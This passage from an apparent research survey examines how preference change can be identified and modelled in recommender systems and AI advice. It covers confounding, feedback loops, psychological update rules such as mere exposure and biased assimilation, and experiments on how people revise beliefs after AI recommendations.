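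If a log shows that a man watches conspiracy videos every night, he may enjoy them and choose well, hate them and reliably choose what he hates, or value nothing and act out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the stranger ones. Reversing both the man's values and his planner, the process that turns his values into actions, gives an explanation of about the same complexity. The habit explanation is probably simpler than a realistic one, which would have to specify his biases in detail. They argue for this last point but do not prove it, and the results depend on a reasonable measure of complexity.

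If the man's viewing doubles, the log is therefore compatible with a shift towards conspiracy content, an equal shift away from it, or no shift in values. Choosing between these requires assumptions that his behaviour can't supply, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative. They take people's routine agreement about what others want as a sign that people share such assumptions. The conditional logit model used by Carroll and colleagues includes one such assumption, that people are more likely to choose what they value more. More plausible explanations, such as β = 2 or a temporary loss of appetite, are a harder problem for a penalty than the easily dismissed idea that the man hates everything he watches.

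Identification results for preferences that change are still rare. *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past* (2026), for instance, leaves them to future work. *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (Pramanik, 2026) compares preferences that evolve independently of people's choices with preferences that respond to them, and proves that the second kind can produce patterns of choice that no model of the first kind can reproduce. Data can therefore sometimes show that choices affect preferences. But in this model the effect comes from what observers infer from the choices, as when investors react to market sentiment, and not from content that a platform shows.

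Pramanik's framework also distinguishes changing tastes from learning about a fixed taste. Someone who is still learning how much they like jazz, and who updates as probability theory prescribes, can't expect their estimate to be higher next month, because they would already have raised it. A predictable upward drift in the estimate is therefore evidence of a real change of taste. The test requires measuring how much people value jazz over time, and people who learn imperfectly could show the same drift.

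### How the recommender distorts its own data

The recommender also influences which choices end up in the log. This causes confounding, which occurs when something affects both what people see and how they respond. For example, a recommender shows horror films mostly to people it predicts will like them, so high ratings from those viewers are weak evidence of how others would respond.

*Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems* (Schmit and Riquelme, 2018) showed that such errors can persist even with unlimited data. In its model, users combine the platform's quality scores with private tastes that the platform can't see. Suppose film A has quality 0.6 and film B has quality 0.5, and each user has an independent 50% chance of especially liking each film, which adds 1 to its value for them. If the platform shows the correct scores, users pick B only when they especially like B and not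 A, so B's ratings average 1.5. Users who don't especially like either film pick A, which lowers its average to 1.27. A platform that ranks films by average rating will therefore wrongly put B first.

The error can also look like a change in preferences. Once B is ranked first, the people with no special liking for either film choose it, and its new ratings average 1.17. That is a third of a point lower than before, although nobody's taste has changed.

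Schmit and Riquelme proved that in a model like this, scores that converge to average ratings mislead a constant share of users forever. Statisticians call such estimators inconsistent. The proof covers only all-or-nothing tastes like those in the example and requires the best two items to be fairly close in quality. With 100 items and a 2% chance that a user especially likes any given one, the gap must be below 0.86. They found the same problem in simulations with other distributions of taste, although the biases can cancel out in special cases.

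Ordinary engineering can reintroduce confounding even when a platform records everything its recommender uses, as Merkov, Rohde and colleagues at the advertising company Criteo point out in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025). Simplifying the inputs, running A/B tests and dividing a recommender into separate modules can all lead a model to ignore information that influenced what users saw.

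Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, tried to remove the recommender's influence using only a single table of users' ratings. They treat observed ratings as true ratings plus the recommender's contribution, and acknowledge that separating the two is impossible without strong assumptions. They make five:

1. The recommender works by finding items with similar ratings.
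2. An average probability can stand in for each user's decisions to follow recommendations.
3. Users' average ratings, and the overall size of each item's ratings, are about the same with and without the recommender.
4. A single number α governs the strength of each round of feedback.
5. The feedback is weak enough for its total effect to stay finite.

Under these assumptions, each broad pattern in the ratings has a true strength t and an observed strength t/(1 − αt²). The formula gives the true ratings up to a scaling factor, but the analyst must supply α. If the observed strength is 2, the true strength is 1 when α = 0.5 and 1.53 when α = 0.1. The method also holds true ratings fixed, so it cannot represent a recommender's effect on someone's taste as a change in their true ratings.

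*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) presents a method, the causal adjustment for feedback loops, that gives more weight to responses that follow unlikely recommendations. The platform can calculate how likely it was to show each item from information it already has, because its recommender picks items according to its current estimate of users' preferences. In the simplest version, if the system shows a horror film to 80% of supposed horror fans and 10% of other users, each fan's rating counts 1.25 times and each other user's rating counts 10 times. The weighted data resemble what the platform would have collected by choosing viewers at random.

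In simulations, this method improved recommendations more than earlier corrections did. But in its causal model, users' true preferences influence ratings and nothing influences the preferences. The method therefore corrects estimates of what people like, but does not by itself measure how a recommender changes what they like. Krauth and colleagues suggest letting preferences vary with time, but only outline this extension.

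### Sequences that the logs do not contain

The simplest version of this adjustment requires overlap, also called positivity, which means the system must have had some chance of showing every recommendation the analyst wants to evaluate. Platforms often break this condition, for example by never recommending the same film twice. Krauth and colleagues get round this by using responses from other times. They assume that a user's response to an item stays the same over time, which is false when preferences change.

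Overlap is much harder to achieve for sequences than for single slates. In the 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the new recommenders chose from six slates at each of ten steps. There were about 60 million possible sequences, but the logs contained 10,000. Suppose, as another example, that an old recommender fills a random 5% of its slates with political outrage. A run of ten such slates would occur about once in 10 trillion sessions, but a recommender trained for engagement might show that run to everyone.

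The model then has to extrapolate. In the first section's worked example, ten steps of content at 1 moved a person from 0 to 0.65, at a constant rate of 0.1. If the rate doubled after five such items in a row, the person would reach 0.81. A log in which no run is longer than five fits both rules equally well, so it can't determine how large the penalty should be for a run of ten.

If logs recorded a person's full internal state, they would need to cover fewer cases, because every combination of state and slate would be enough, whatever sequence had led there. But the state is hidden, so the model has to infer it from a history that may be unlike any in the logs.

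### What restores identifiability, and at what cost

Random slates remove the confounding, because the system's predictions about a user no longer affect what the user sees. But they also make recommendations worse, and Zielnicki and colleagues estimated that fully random recommendations would reduce engagement on Netflix by 16%. They ran smaller experiments, which reduce engagement less, by randomly raising or lowering the share of recommendations from different categories and measuring which titles people switched between. Their model's predictions of this switching had a correlation of 0.86 with the experimental results.

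A platform can also make better use of its existing randomness. Recommenders and chatbots often choose partly by chance, so each interaction resembles an experiment on one person. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, propose recording one item the system could have shown but didn't, and how likely it was relative to the item shown. They prove that this identifies the effect of a feature such as friendliness, even if unrecorded factors influence both the user and the options. For a chatbot, this means generating a second answer for each interaction in the sample, which doubles the cost of using the model. The estimate also includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies friendliness in that system's answers.

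Logs from several policies provide another source of variation. If a platform assigned users to policies at random, analysts can use the assignment to estimate the effect of the content that each policy favoured. This assumes that the policy affects users only through that content. The assumption fails if strategic users notice a new algorithm and change their clicking habits.

None of this resolves the opening example. A randomised experiment might show that a new feed raised clicks from 62% to 73%, but not whether it changed u or β. It would help to measure preferences against a fixed standard. Research on school choice can use distance, expressing preferences as willingness to travel, provided that where families live is unrelated to their unobserved tastes. A video platform could try the same with adverts. Suppose that an advert before a video lowers its value by 0.5. If the feed raised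 u to 1, the click rate with the advert is σ(0.5), or 62%. If it raised β to 2, the rate is σ(2 × 0), or 50%. The logs now differ, but interpreting them requires assuming that the user's dislike of adverts stayed the same.

The platform could also ask people directly about their beliefs. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) did this for six months with more than 1,000 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They randomly divided each user's likely recommendations into films they recommended and asked about, films they only asked about, and films they left alone. When users had been unsure about a film, recommending it made them more certain and moved their expected rating towards the site's prediction. Clicks alone could not have distinguished this change in beliefs from a change in taste. But asking also changed what people watched. Users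 watched 1.2% of the films that were left alone. Asking about a film raised this by 0.2 percentage points, while recommending and asking about it raised it by 1.8 points.

People's answers contain information that a recommender lacks. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) found that MovieLens members predicted their own later ratings better than the site did. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) publishes such predictions, along with how certain people were and what the site recommended to them. It also records the questions people ignored, so researchers can check whether those who answer differ from those who don't. But treating answers as preferences is a normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that the order of questions can change how people assess their own values.

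Users' answers about their interests can reveal change only if the platform keeps the earlier ones. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) analysed six months of logs from a news app that asks users to weight their interests when they join and lets them revise the weights later. The available data include only the latest weights for each of the 1,583 user profiles, so they can't show whose stated interests changed, or when.

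## Hand-built models of how tastes respond to exposure

Logs alone aren't enough to identify a single model of preference change, so some researchers take the rule for how preferences change from psychology. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) turned three well-known psychological effects into models of how preferences change over time. They represent preferences u and items x as Carroll and colleagues do, and model a person's rating of an item as x·u plus noise.

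### Three effects as equations

Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In a classic case from the 1960s, a person attended a course at Oregon State University inside a black bag, and the other students were hostile at first but later became friendly. The rule is

u(t+1) = u(t) + γ(x(t) − u(t))

This is the rule from the first section's worked example, with γ as the share of the gap between taste and content that one exposure closes. Under this rule, if a feed keeps showing one kind of content, the person's taste ends up matching it, even if they hated it at first.

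The effect is well established, but much of the research used meaningless stimuli, such as Japanese characters shown to people who can't read them. Curmei and colleagues give more weight to an experiment with pictures of invented products, in which each extra viewing raised attractiveness ratings by 0.2 points on a 7-point scale. When the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain was only 0.03 points. If ratings start at 4 and exposure moves them towards 7, these gains correspond roughly to γ = 0.07 and γ = 0.01. Ten exposures would then close about half of the gap in the first case and a tenth in the second.

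Operant conditioning is the tendency to repeat what has been rewarding and avoid what has been unpleasant. In the model, what matters is whether an item is better or worse than expected:

u(t+1) = u(t) + γ|s(t)| · (sign(s(t)) · x(t) − u(t))

s(t) = arctan(r(t) − e(t))

r(t) is the current rating, and e(t) is the expected rating, an average of past ratings in which a rating from τ steps ago has weight δ^τ. A lower δ means a shorter memory. The arctan function limits the effect of extreme surprises. A pleasant surprise moves the person's taste towards the item, and a disappointment moves it towards the item's opposite, −x. The subtraction in s(t) is reversed in the paper, but the paper's explanation and simulations require the order used here.

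Under this rule, a person who repeatedly sees one kind of content goes through a cycle. They enjoy the content more than they expected, so they like it more, and their next rating exceeds their expectations again. Eventually their expectations catch up, and a slightly disappointing item starts a decline in their preference. Ratings fall faster than expectations, so each item disappoints them more than the last, until they have almost no preference left. Their expectations then fall too, and the cycle can restart.

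This rule has the weakest evidence of the three. The most relevant experiment varied prices, shipping costs and delivery times at two simulated online shops, and a significant fraction of participants followed these incentives. This shows that rewards affect where people shop, but it doesn't show that they change what people value. Curmei and colleagues acknowledge that operant conditioning is a theory of behaviour and that applying it to preferences requires an extra assumption.

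Hedonic adaptation is the return of happiness to a usual level after a change. The rule is

u(t+1) = u(t) + γ(b − u(t))

where b is a fixed baseline and γ is the speed of return. The content x does not appear, so the person returns to b whatever the feed shows.

Curmei and colleagues cite four experiments with 100-point scales. Students' happiness with a sticker they had chosen fell by 4.5 points over three days. Enjoyment of an image fell by 1.75 to 7.75 points over six 10-second viewings, depending on its sentimental value. Enjoyment of a song was 15 points lower after one minute than after 10 seconds, and enjoyment of a painting fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings. These effects are substantial, but they show people tiring of a particular thing while they have it, which is closer to satiation than to what the equation describes. Evidence for the equation would have to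 show that a taste for jazz, for example, returns to its old level regardless of what the person hears.

### Simulated users and the test of plausibility

Curmei and colleagues simulated users who followed these rules, with recommenders that estimated their preferences from ratings. Under mere exposure, a recommender that always picked the item with the highest predicted rating drew users' tastes to that item, while one that picked at random kept tastes near neutral. Recommenders that favoured well-liked items but kept some randomness made tastes drift across the range of content. Under operant conditioning, ratings oscillated, and the swings were larger and faster when the recommender favoured well-liked items more strongly. Adding a little hedonic adaptation biased these movements towards the baseline without stopping them. The patterns persisted when the recommender knew users' exact preferences,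 so estimation errors did not cause them.

They also tested a recommender that showed only content in the direction the user's tastes had just moved. With fixed preferences, it did worse than the standard method. With mere exposure, it produced higher engagement and more diverse consumption, because it kept pushing users toward new tastes. A platform that judged its recommenders by engagement and diversity would therefore have chosen the one designed to change users' tastes.

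They propose judging a preference model by stating the psychological effect and the evidence for it, writing the effect as an equation, deriving predictions and comparing these with data from a real recommender, though they did not carry out the last step. By their standard, a model is suspect if it makes interest in some content grow without limit. Their three rules avoid this, even in combination, provided that the rates add up to no more than 1. But they also consider it implausible for someone to end up consuming only one type of content, which their mere-exposure rule produces when the recommender always picks the favourite. They know of no psychological evidence for the oscillations, and accept that these may point to a weakness in their equation.

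### Moving away from disliked content

Under mere exposure, a committed socialist who sees enough conservative videos becomes a conservative. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, instead assume biased assimilation, in which people move towards content they already like and away from content they dislike:

ũ(t+1) = u(t) + η (x(t)·u(t)) x(t)

u(t+1) = ũ(t+1) / ‖ũ(t+1)‖

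The second line rescales preferences to length 1, which keeps them on a sphere. Items also have length 1, so x·u measures only how closely the directions agree, from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). η sets how strongly people respond.

If a system repeats one item, the tangent of the angle between the person's taste and the item shrinks by a factor of 1 + η at each step. Suppose η = 0.1 and the person starts with a slight liking for the item of 0.2. Their liking reaches 0.47 after ten showings, 0.81 after twenty and over 0.99 after fifty. Someone who starts at −0.2 moves towards −1 at the same rate.

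This makes it very easy to please a single user. Regret is the total shortfall from a perfect rating of 1 at every step. In the example, it levels off at about 12, however long the person keeps watching. Recommending any item the person likes at all keeps the total finite, and a better first guess only makes it smaller. If the person's tastes are unknown, the system can try one of two contrasting items for a while and switch if the ratings are negative on average. Under mild conditions, regret then grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The system gets high ratings while learning almost nothing about the person, because the person's tastes shift to match the item. People with somewhat different tastes all end up matching the nearest available item, a loss of variety that Dean and Morgenstern call "mode collapse."

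They therefore consider a different goal, keeping u(t) close to u(0), as in the first "safe" course of Carroll and colleagues. Repeating a single item fails unless it matches the person's taste exactly, but a random mixture can succeed. If the system shows item i with probability α_i, the average update multiplies u by I + ηΣ, where I is the identity matrix and Σ = Σ_i α_i x_i x_iᵀ. Repeated multiplication turns preferences towards the dominant eigenvector of Σ, the direction that Σ stretches most, so the system has to choose probabilities that make u(0) the dominant eigenvector.

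Suppose two items lie 30° either side of a person's taste and the system shows each half the time. Σ then scales the direction of the person's taste by 0.75 and the perpendicular direction by 0.25, so the two items' pulls cancel and the taste stays roughly where it is. If the items lie 50° either side, the factors are 0.41 and 0.59, and the same even mixture moves the person away from their original taste.

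The method requires several conditions:

1. The system knows the person's initial preferences. In principle it could infer them from exact ratings of sufficiently varied items, but Dean and Morgenstern leave the method for doing so to future work.
2. Some positively weighted mix of the available items, with disliked ones reversed, points in the direction of those preferences. No item may have too much weight for how well it matches them.
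3. The items in the mix do not point away from one another or from the person's preferences.
4. The person becomes less responsive over time, with η replaced by η/(t + s), where η and s are large enough. If responsiveness stays constant, each new item keeps jolting the person's taste.

The guarantee is also weak in practice. In the 30° example, even if an unspecified constant in the proof is only 1, the 95% bound places no limit on drift until the person has seen more than 100,000 items.

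### A changing user and a learning recommender

The recommender usually changes too, because it learns from the person whose tastes it is affecting. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues studied this loop in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), using a rule based on clicks. A person's interest in an item is a number μ, and they click with probability σ(μ), where σ is the function from the previous section. A click raises μ by δ, and ignoring the item lowers μ by δ. When μ is above zero, a click is more likely than not, so interest tends to keep rising.

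The paper calls interest weakly degenerate if it strays arbitrarily far from its starting point, and strongly degenerate if it also never comes back. Weak degeneracy requires little more than some chance that interest rises when it is high and some chance that it falls when it is low. Strong degeneracy also requires steps of limited size and an average outward drift that doesn't fade.

In simulations with 100 items, five on screen at a time and 5,000 steps, every recommender except a random one soon narrowed the user's strongest interests to about five items. The random one also changed interests, but much more slowly. A recommender given the user's exact interests caused faster drift than two standard algorithms that had to learn them. Adding a little randomness to that recommender sped up the drift further, because it turned up items whose appeal grew more quickly, while larger amounts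 slowed the drift. The best remedy was a steady supply of new items combined with continued exploration.

These results depend on the assumption that interest can grow forever, which is why Curmei and colleagues criticise the model. The simulation also drew δ from the range −0.01 to 0.01. For the half of items with a negative δ, a click lowers interest, so it keeps returning towards zero. The paper applies its theorem on strong degeneracy to every item, but the theorem's conditions hold only for positive δ.

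*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a feedback loop in which tastes stay bounded. The user's tastes follow the mere-exposure rule, with a γ that declines over time. The recommender treats preferences as fixed, estimates them from ratings, and shows items with probabilities proportional to exp(k · predicted rating). With a higher k, it favours items with high predicted ratings more strongly and explores less.

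In the long run, the pair can settle only where the recommender's estimate equals the user's preferences, and the preferences equal the average of what the recommender shows. With two opposite items at +1 and −1, this gives

u = tanh(k·u)

For k up to 1, the only solution is u = 0, so the user ends up neutral whatever their initial taste. For k = 2, there are two more solutions, at about 0.96 and −0.96. A user who starts out neutral can end up at either extreme, depending on which items happen to come up early. Lankireddy and colleagues state that all such resting points are stable, but in this example the neutral point is unstable at k = 2, since the slightest nudge moves the user away from it. In their simulation with three items, users with different initial tastes converged to the same point at k = 7 and to different points at k = 8.

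The recommender's estimate is accurate in the end even though it wrongly assumes that preferences are fixed, so accurate predictions don't rule out that a system has influenced its users. The thesis also finds that when many users share a recommender, frequent users can influence the tastes of others through it, so one person's baseline may depend on what other people watch.

### Whether stopping undoes the change

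The rules differ most in what happens after exposure ends. Suppose a person whose liking for some content starts at 0.2 sees it ten times, then sees nothing for ten steps. In this table, γ and η are 0.1, δ is 0.9, the baseline b is 0.2, ratings have no noise, and the person initially expects a rating of zero. In the last row, mere exposure has a rate of 0.1 and hedonic adaptation a rate of 0.05. Terms that depend on content have no effect when the person sees nothing.

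| Rule | Start | After ten exposures | Ten steps after stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Operant conditioning | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Biased assimilation | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Hedonic adaptation | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Mere exposure with hedonic adaptation | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.46 |

Only the last rule produces a shift that fades. Its retention, the share of the immediate effect that remains later, is 60% after ten steps and approaches zero over time. Under mere exposure alone, the shift is permanent if the person leaves the platform, but other content can still reverse it. For example, ten items at 0.2 would lower liking from 0.72 to 0.38. A penalty based on the person's state a year later could therefore be large under one rule and almost zero under another, even if both fitted the first ten exposures.

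Conclusions about how users can protect themselves depend on the same choice. In further experiments by Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, simulated users who clicked less and less always returned to their original opinion, while those who kept clicking at a fixed rate drifted furthest. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) explains the reasoning behind such models, which is that hedonic adaptation should return people to their innate preferences when they consume less recommended content. If mere exposure were the only effect, consuming less would slow further change but would not reverse the change that had already happened.

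### Evidence from real users

Recent work has more often built on these effects than tested them. *Ads that Stick* (Darmasubramanian, Pareek and colleagues, 2025) uses all three to schedule adverts, but with different equations. Mere exposure and hedonic adaptation together give each advert a benefit that depends only on how many came before it. Operant conditioning is modelled as annoyance, which fades by a factor of δ per unit of time after each advert. A pause therefore reduces the annoyance, whereas it changes nothing in the equation of Curmei and colleagues. *Ads that Stick* cites Curmei and colleagues for a real-world δ of 0.98, but they fitted no data from real users.

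Music streaming offers a more direct test, because people play the same song many times. In *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025), Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues analysed about 11 million interactions by 40,600 users of the streaming service Deezer. They counted a song as played if the user listened for at least 30 seconds, and as skipped otherwise. After the first listen, the chance that a user would play a song rather than skip it rose with the number of previous plays, peaked at around ten and then declined.

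The rise fits mere exposure and the decline fits satiation, but the equations above do not easily combine to give this curve. When one person hears one song repeatedly, any mixture of the mere-exposure and hedonic-adaptation rules moves liking in only one direction, so it can't rise and then fall. A model of one person would need an extra component, such as a separate state for boredom. The average over many people could still peak if some warmed to songs quickly while others slowly tired of them. Sguerra and colleagues also found that the time since the last play matters, with listening peaking after about 24 hours, which none of these rules would predict.

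However, the songs were not randomly assigned, and skipping a song may reflect a passing mood rather than a change in taste. *Familiarizing with Music* (2025) notes that people stream familiar music more often than unfamiliar music, but they may have liked the familiar music all along.

Liking can also grow with exposure because people are finding out what they already enjoy. The models of Curmei and colleagues leave this out, since their users have preferences even for content they have never seen. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models only this discovery. People in the model estimate their own tastes from what they have consumed, so what they learn depends on how their experiences vary together. Someone who only ever hears piano and saxophone together can't tell which of the two they like. A provider can speed up discovery by offering goods one at a time,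 or slow it down and sustain mistaken demand by limiting variation. A penalty based on the mere-exposure rule would count a listener's discovery that they already loved the saxophone as an induced shift in preference.

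## Psychological theories of attitude and belief change as update rules

The rules in the previous section describe how tastes change with how much people see of different content. Chatbots also give reasons and advice. How much these change someone's mind may depend on how strong the reasons are, how far the message is from what the person already thinks, and how much thought they give it. To use a theory of persuasion as a dynamics model, a designer has to write it as an equation and find a way to measure everything in the equation. Some theories already include equations, but those stated only in words can be turned into equations in several ways.

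### Bayesian updating as the reference case

Let p be the probability a person gives to a claim. The log-odds of the claim are log(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at 50% and has no upper or lower limit. In this form, Bayes' rule is an addition:

log-odds after = log-odds before + log[ P(message | claim true) / P(message | claim false) ]

Suppose a user thinks a chatbot endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Its endorsement of a claim multiplies the user's odds that the claim is true by 4. A user who started at 50% moves to 80%, while one who started at 2% moves only to 7.5%. A user at exactly 0% or 100% never moves.

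The rule requires measuring the person's belief before the message and their estimate of how often this source would send the same message if the claim were false. No interaction log records that estimate.

### Averaging, anchoring and distance

In Norman Anderson's information integration theory, an attitude is a weighted average of everything the person has taken in, including their initial attitude s₀:

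u(n) = (w₀·s₀ + Σ wᵢ·xᵢ) / (w₀ + Σ wᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the position of message i and wᵢ is its weight. If the initial attitude has a weight of 9 and each message a weight of 1, the first message closes a tenth of the gap between the attitude and the message, as in the first section's worked example. The second closes an eleventh and the third a twelfth. Ten messages at 1 therefore move a neutral person to 0.53, compared with 0.65 if each closed a tenth of the gap. Averaging also differs from Bayesian updating when a message is only mildly supportive. A person at 0.9 who hears a message at 0.6 moves down, while a Bayesian who takes the message as evidence in favour moves up. A modeller has to estimate the weights, usually from people's ratings of many combinations of messages.

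In Anderson's average, new messages gradually swamp the initial attitude. The Friedkin–Johnsen model gives it a permanent pull instead. As *Countering Election Sway* (2025) explains, each person in this model has an innate opinion as well as the one they express, and a common variant lets people differ in how easily others persuade them. The model describes groups, but a version for one person and a feed is

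u(t+1) = λ·[u(t) + a(x(t) − u(t))] + (1 − λ)·s

where s is the innate opinion and λ is the person's susceptibility. Algebraically, this is the mixture of mere exposure and hedonic adaptation from the previous section, with s as the baseline. The rates used there, 0.1 and 0.05, correspond to λ = 0.95 and a = 0.105. A feed that repeats one message forever then moves the person only two thirds of the way towards it. The modeller needs to know λ and the person's opinion before any exposure, which is hard to recover for someone who has used a platform for years.

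Social judgement theory, which Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland set out in 1961, holds that people accept messages close to their own position and reject distant ones, which may even push them further away. Bounded confidence models simplify this to a threshold rule in which two people influence each other only if their opinions differ by less than some amount ε, as *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments* (2022) describes. These models became popular because they explain why disagreement persists. If opinions start evenly spread between 0 and 1, the population settles into roughly 1/(2ε) separate groups, according to *Hierarchical Consensus Formation Reduces the Influence of Opinion Bias* (2012). Setting ε in a user model requires measuring which positions each person finds acceptable.

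Suppose a chatbot argues for a position at 80 on a 100-point scale of agreement. One user is a mild sceptic at 60 and another is a firm opponent at 10, so their distances d from the message are 20 and 70. Under averaging, each user moves 0.3d toward the message. Under bounded confidence, a user moves by the same amount if d is below 50 and otherwise does not move. Under a simple rule that includes rejection, each user moves by 0.3d(1 − d/50), which is negative when d is above 50, so the opponent moves away from the message.

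| Rule | Sceptic at 60 | Opponent at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted averaging | +6 | +21 |
| Bounded confidence | +6 | 0 |
| Social judgement with rejection | +3.6 | −8.4 |

The same message moves an opponent toward its position under the averaging model and away from it under social judgement theory. A system rewarded for persuasion would therefore seek out opponents if the averaging model were right and avoid them if social judgement theory were right.

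Takács, Flache and Mäs (2014), in *Is there negative social influence?*, tested these predictions against each other. They asked 89 sociology students for their opinions on issues with no factual answer, showed them one other person's opinion, and asked again. Across 617 cases, the students' average shift towards the other person's opinion grew roughly linearly with the initial disagreement. The fitted equation gives a shift of 2 points at a distance of 20 and 15 points at a distance of 70, which favours averaging. The slope may overstate the influence, because a student whose first answer was carelessly extreme would probably have given a more moderate second answer anyway.

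In a second experiment, the researchers made some partners unlikeable, for instance by revealing that the partner had acted selfishly in a game. Dissonance and related theories predict that people shift their opinions away from those of people they dislike. But such shifts made up 8.7% of first responses with this treatment and 7.4% without it, and the average shift did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

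Other experiments are less clear. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes one in which people's relative confidence, not the distance between their opinions, determined whether they kept their answer, compromised or copied. In another, on wealth redistribution, people converged more with peers they felt close to, which supports bounded confidence. The evidence that people move away from distant messages is weak. A follow-up to the work of Takács and colleagues found this effect only when strong disagreement coincided with ideological difference.

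### Careful thought, shortcuts and choices

The Elaboration Likelihood Model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, concerns how people process a message. Those with the motivation and ability to think it over respond to the quality of its arguments. Others rely on cues, such as how confident or expert the source seems. One way to write this is

Δu = e·k·q + (1 − e)·m·c

where e is the amount of careful thought, from 0 to 1, q is the quality of the arguments, c is the strength of the cues, and k and m are the person's responsiveness to each. q can be negative, because weak arguments may put careful readers off. The variable that distinguishes this model is e. Researchers estimate it by asking people to list their thoughts, or manipulate it by distracting them.

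The model also predicts that change produced by careful thought lasts longer, so the two terms need separate rates of decay. Suppose 95% of the first term survives each week, but only 70% of the second. After eight weeks, a user who moved 10 points entirely through careful thought would keep 6.6 of them, while a user who moved 10 points entirely through cues would keep 0.6. A penalty calculated at the end of the conversation would be the same for both.

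Cognitive dissonance theory, which Leon Festinger published in 1957, implies that choices can change preferences. After choosing between two attractive options, people tend to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, which makes them more comfortable with the decision. A simple rule raises the value of the chosen option by κ(1 − |v₁ − v₂|) and lowers the other by the same amount, where v₁ and v₂ are their values on a scale from 0 to 1. With κ = 0.05, a chosen option worth 0.60 rises to about 0.65, and a rejected one worth 0.55 falls to about 0.50. The effect is largest for close choices, so a recommender could change tastes just by showing certain items side by side. A random recommender would also change tastes this way, so the effect should be modeled for both the baseline and the policy.

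The modeller needs ratings from before and after the choice, but comparing them is not enough to show that the choice changed the person's preferences because, as with repeated viewing, the person may have preferred the chosen option all along. Someone who rates two films equally and then picks the first probably liked it slightly more, so their next ratings will tend to favour it even if the choice changed nothing. Assigning the film at random would remove this problem, but also the choice that is supposed to cause the effect. The modeller can instead compare people who rate twice and then choose with people who rate, choose and then rate again.

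### Tests of direction and tests of amount

Calculating a penalty requires knowing how far people move, but many psychological experiments test only which group moves further, or in which direction. Researchers have mostly tested the Elaboration Likelihood Model and dissonance theory this way. Finding that strong arguments persuade attentive readers more than weak arguments do does not give values for k, m or the rates of decay.

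The averaging models have a better record. *Countering Election Sway* repeats a claim by Friedkin and Bullo that the Friedkin–Johnsen model is the only model of opinion change whose predictions have been checked in a consistent series of experiments on people. Other models have at least been fitted to data. For *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* (2013), 59 people answered 15 general-knowledge questions, saw another participant's estimate and confidence, and revised their answers. The researchers used these revisions to build a model that includes changes in confidence, which most models of opinion leave out.

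Most work on bounded confidence still consists of simulations. Researchers could use the 2013 data to set a threshold, but *Person-to-person opinion dynamics* (2022) points out that the data show a more nuanced pattern than a threshold can capture. The participants were also responding to another person's number, and an AI system that gives advice may have a different effect.

### How people update on an AI's advice

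*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) compares three update rules on 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after AI advice. The DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the advice. The 377 American participants looked at photos of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. An AI assistant then announced "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimate. The assistant was right about 76% of the photos. Giving half the participants information about its accuracy made little difference to how they updated.

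Three patterns emerged:

1. People with extreme beliefs barely moved when the AI agreed with them.
2. People with extreme beliefs moved furthest when it disagreed. Those who gave at most a 10% chance that someone was over 21, and then saw the opposite recommendation, went from 2.5% to 31.8% on average.
3. People with moderate beliefs moved less. Those just on the other side of 50% from the AI's recommendation moved about 8 percentage points.

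The quasi-Bayesian model keeps the addition of log-odds but lets people misweight its parts:

log-odds after = α + β₂·(log-odds before) + β₁·(log likelihood ratio)

People gave the advice about half its Bayesian weight (estimated β₁ = 0.51) and also discounted their own starting point (estimated β₂ = 0.78). The estimate of α, a general lean towards "over 21", was 0.14.

The Contraction Rule is Anderson's averaging for a single message. It mixes the old belief with a fixed belief that represents the advice. After the advice "More likely Over 21", the new belief was 0.70 times the old one plus 0.30 times 85%.

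Under weighted Inertial Updating, people whose belief already fits the advice don't change it. The advice "More likely Over 21" fits any belief of at least 50%, so only people below 50% respond, and they move 56% of the way to 50%. This is nearly the reverse of bounded confidence, because advice moves only people who disagree with it, and moves those who disagree most the furthest.

The table applies these estimates to three people who see "More likely Over 21". The Bayesian row uses the AI's true rates of giving this advice, 82.5% for people over 21 and 30% for people under 21. It assumes the AI's errors are unrelated to the participant's. The last row gives the average changes Kovach and colleagues observed in people with similar starting beliefs.

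| Change in percentage points | Starting at 2.5% | Starting at 45% | Starting at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | +4 | +24 | +3 |
| Quasi-Bayesian | +7 | +17 | 0 |
| Contraction Rule | +25 | +12 | −3 |
| Weighted Inertial Updating | +27 | +3 | 0 |
| Observed | +29 | about +8 | less than 1 either way |

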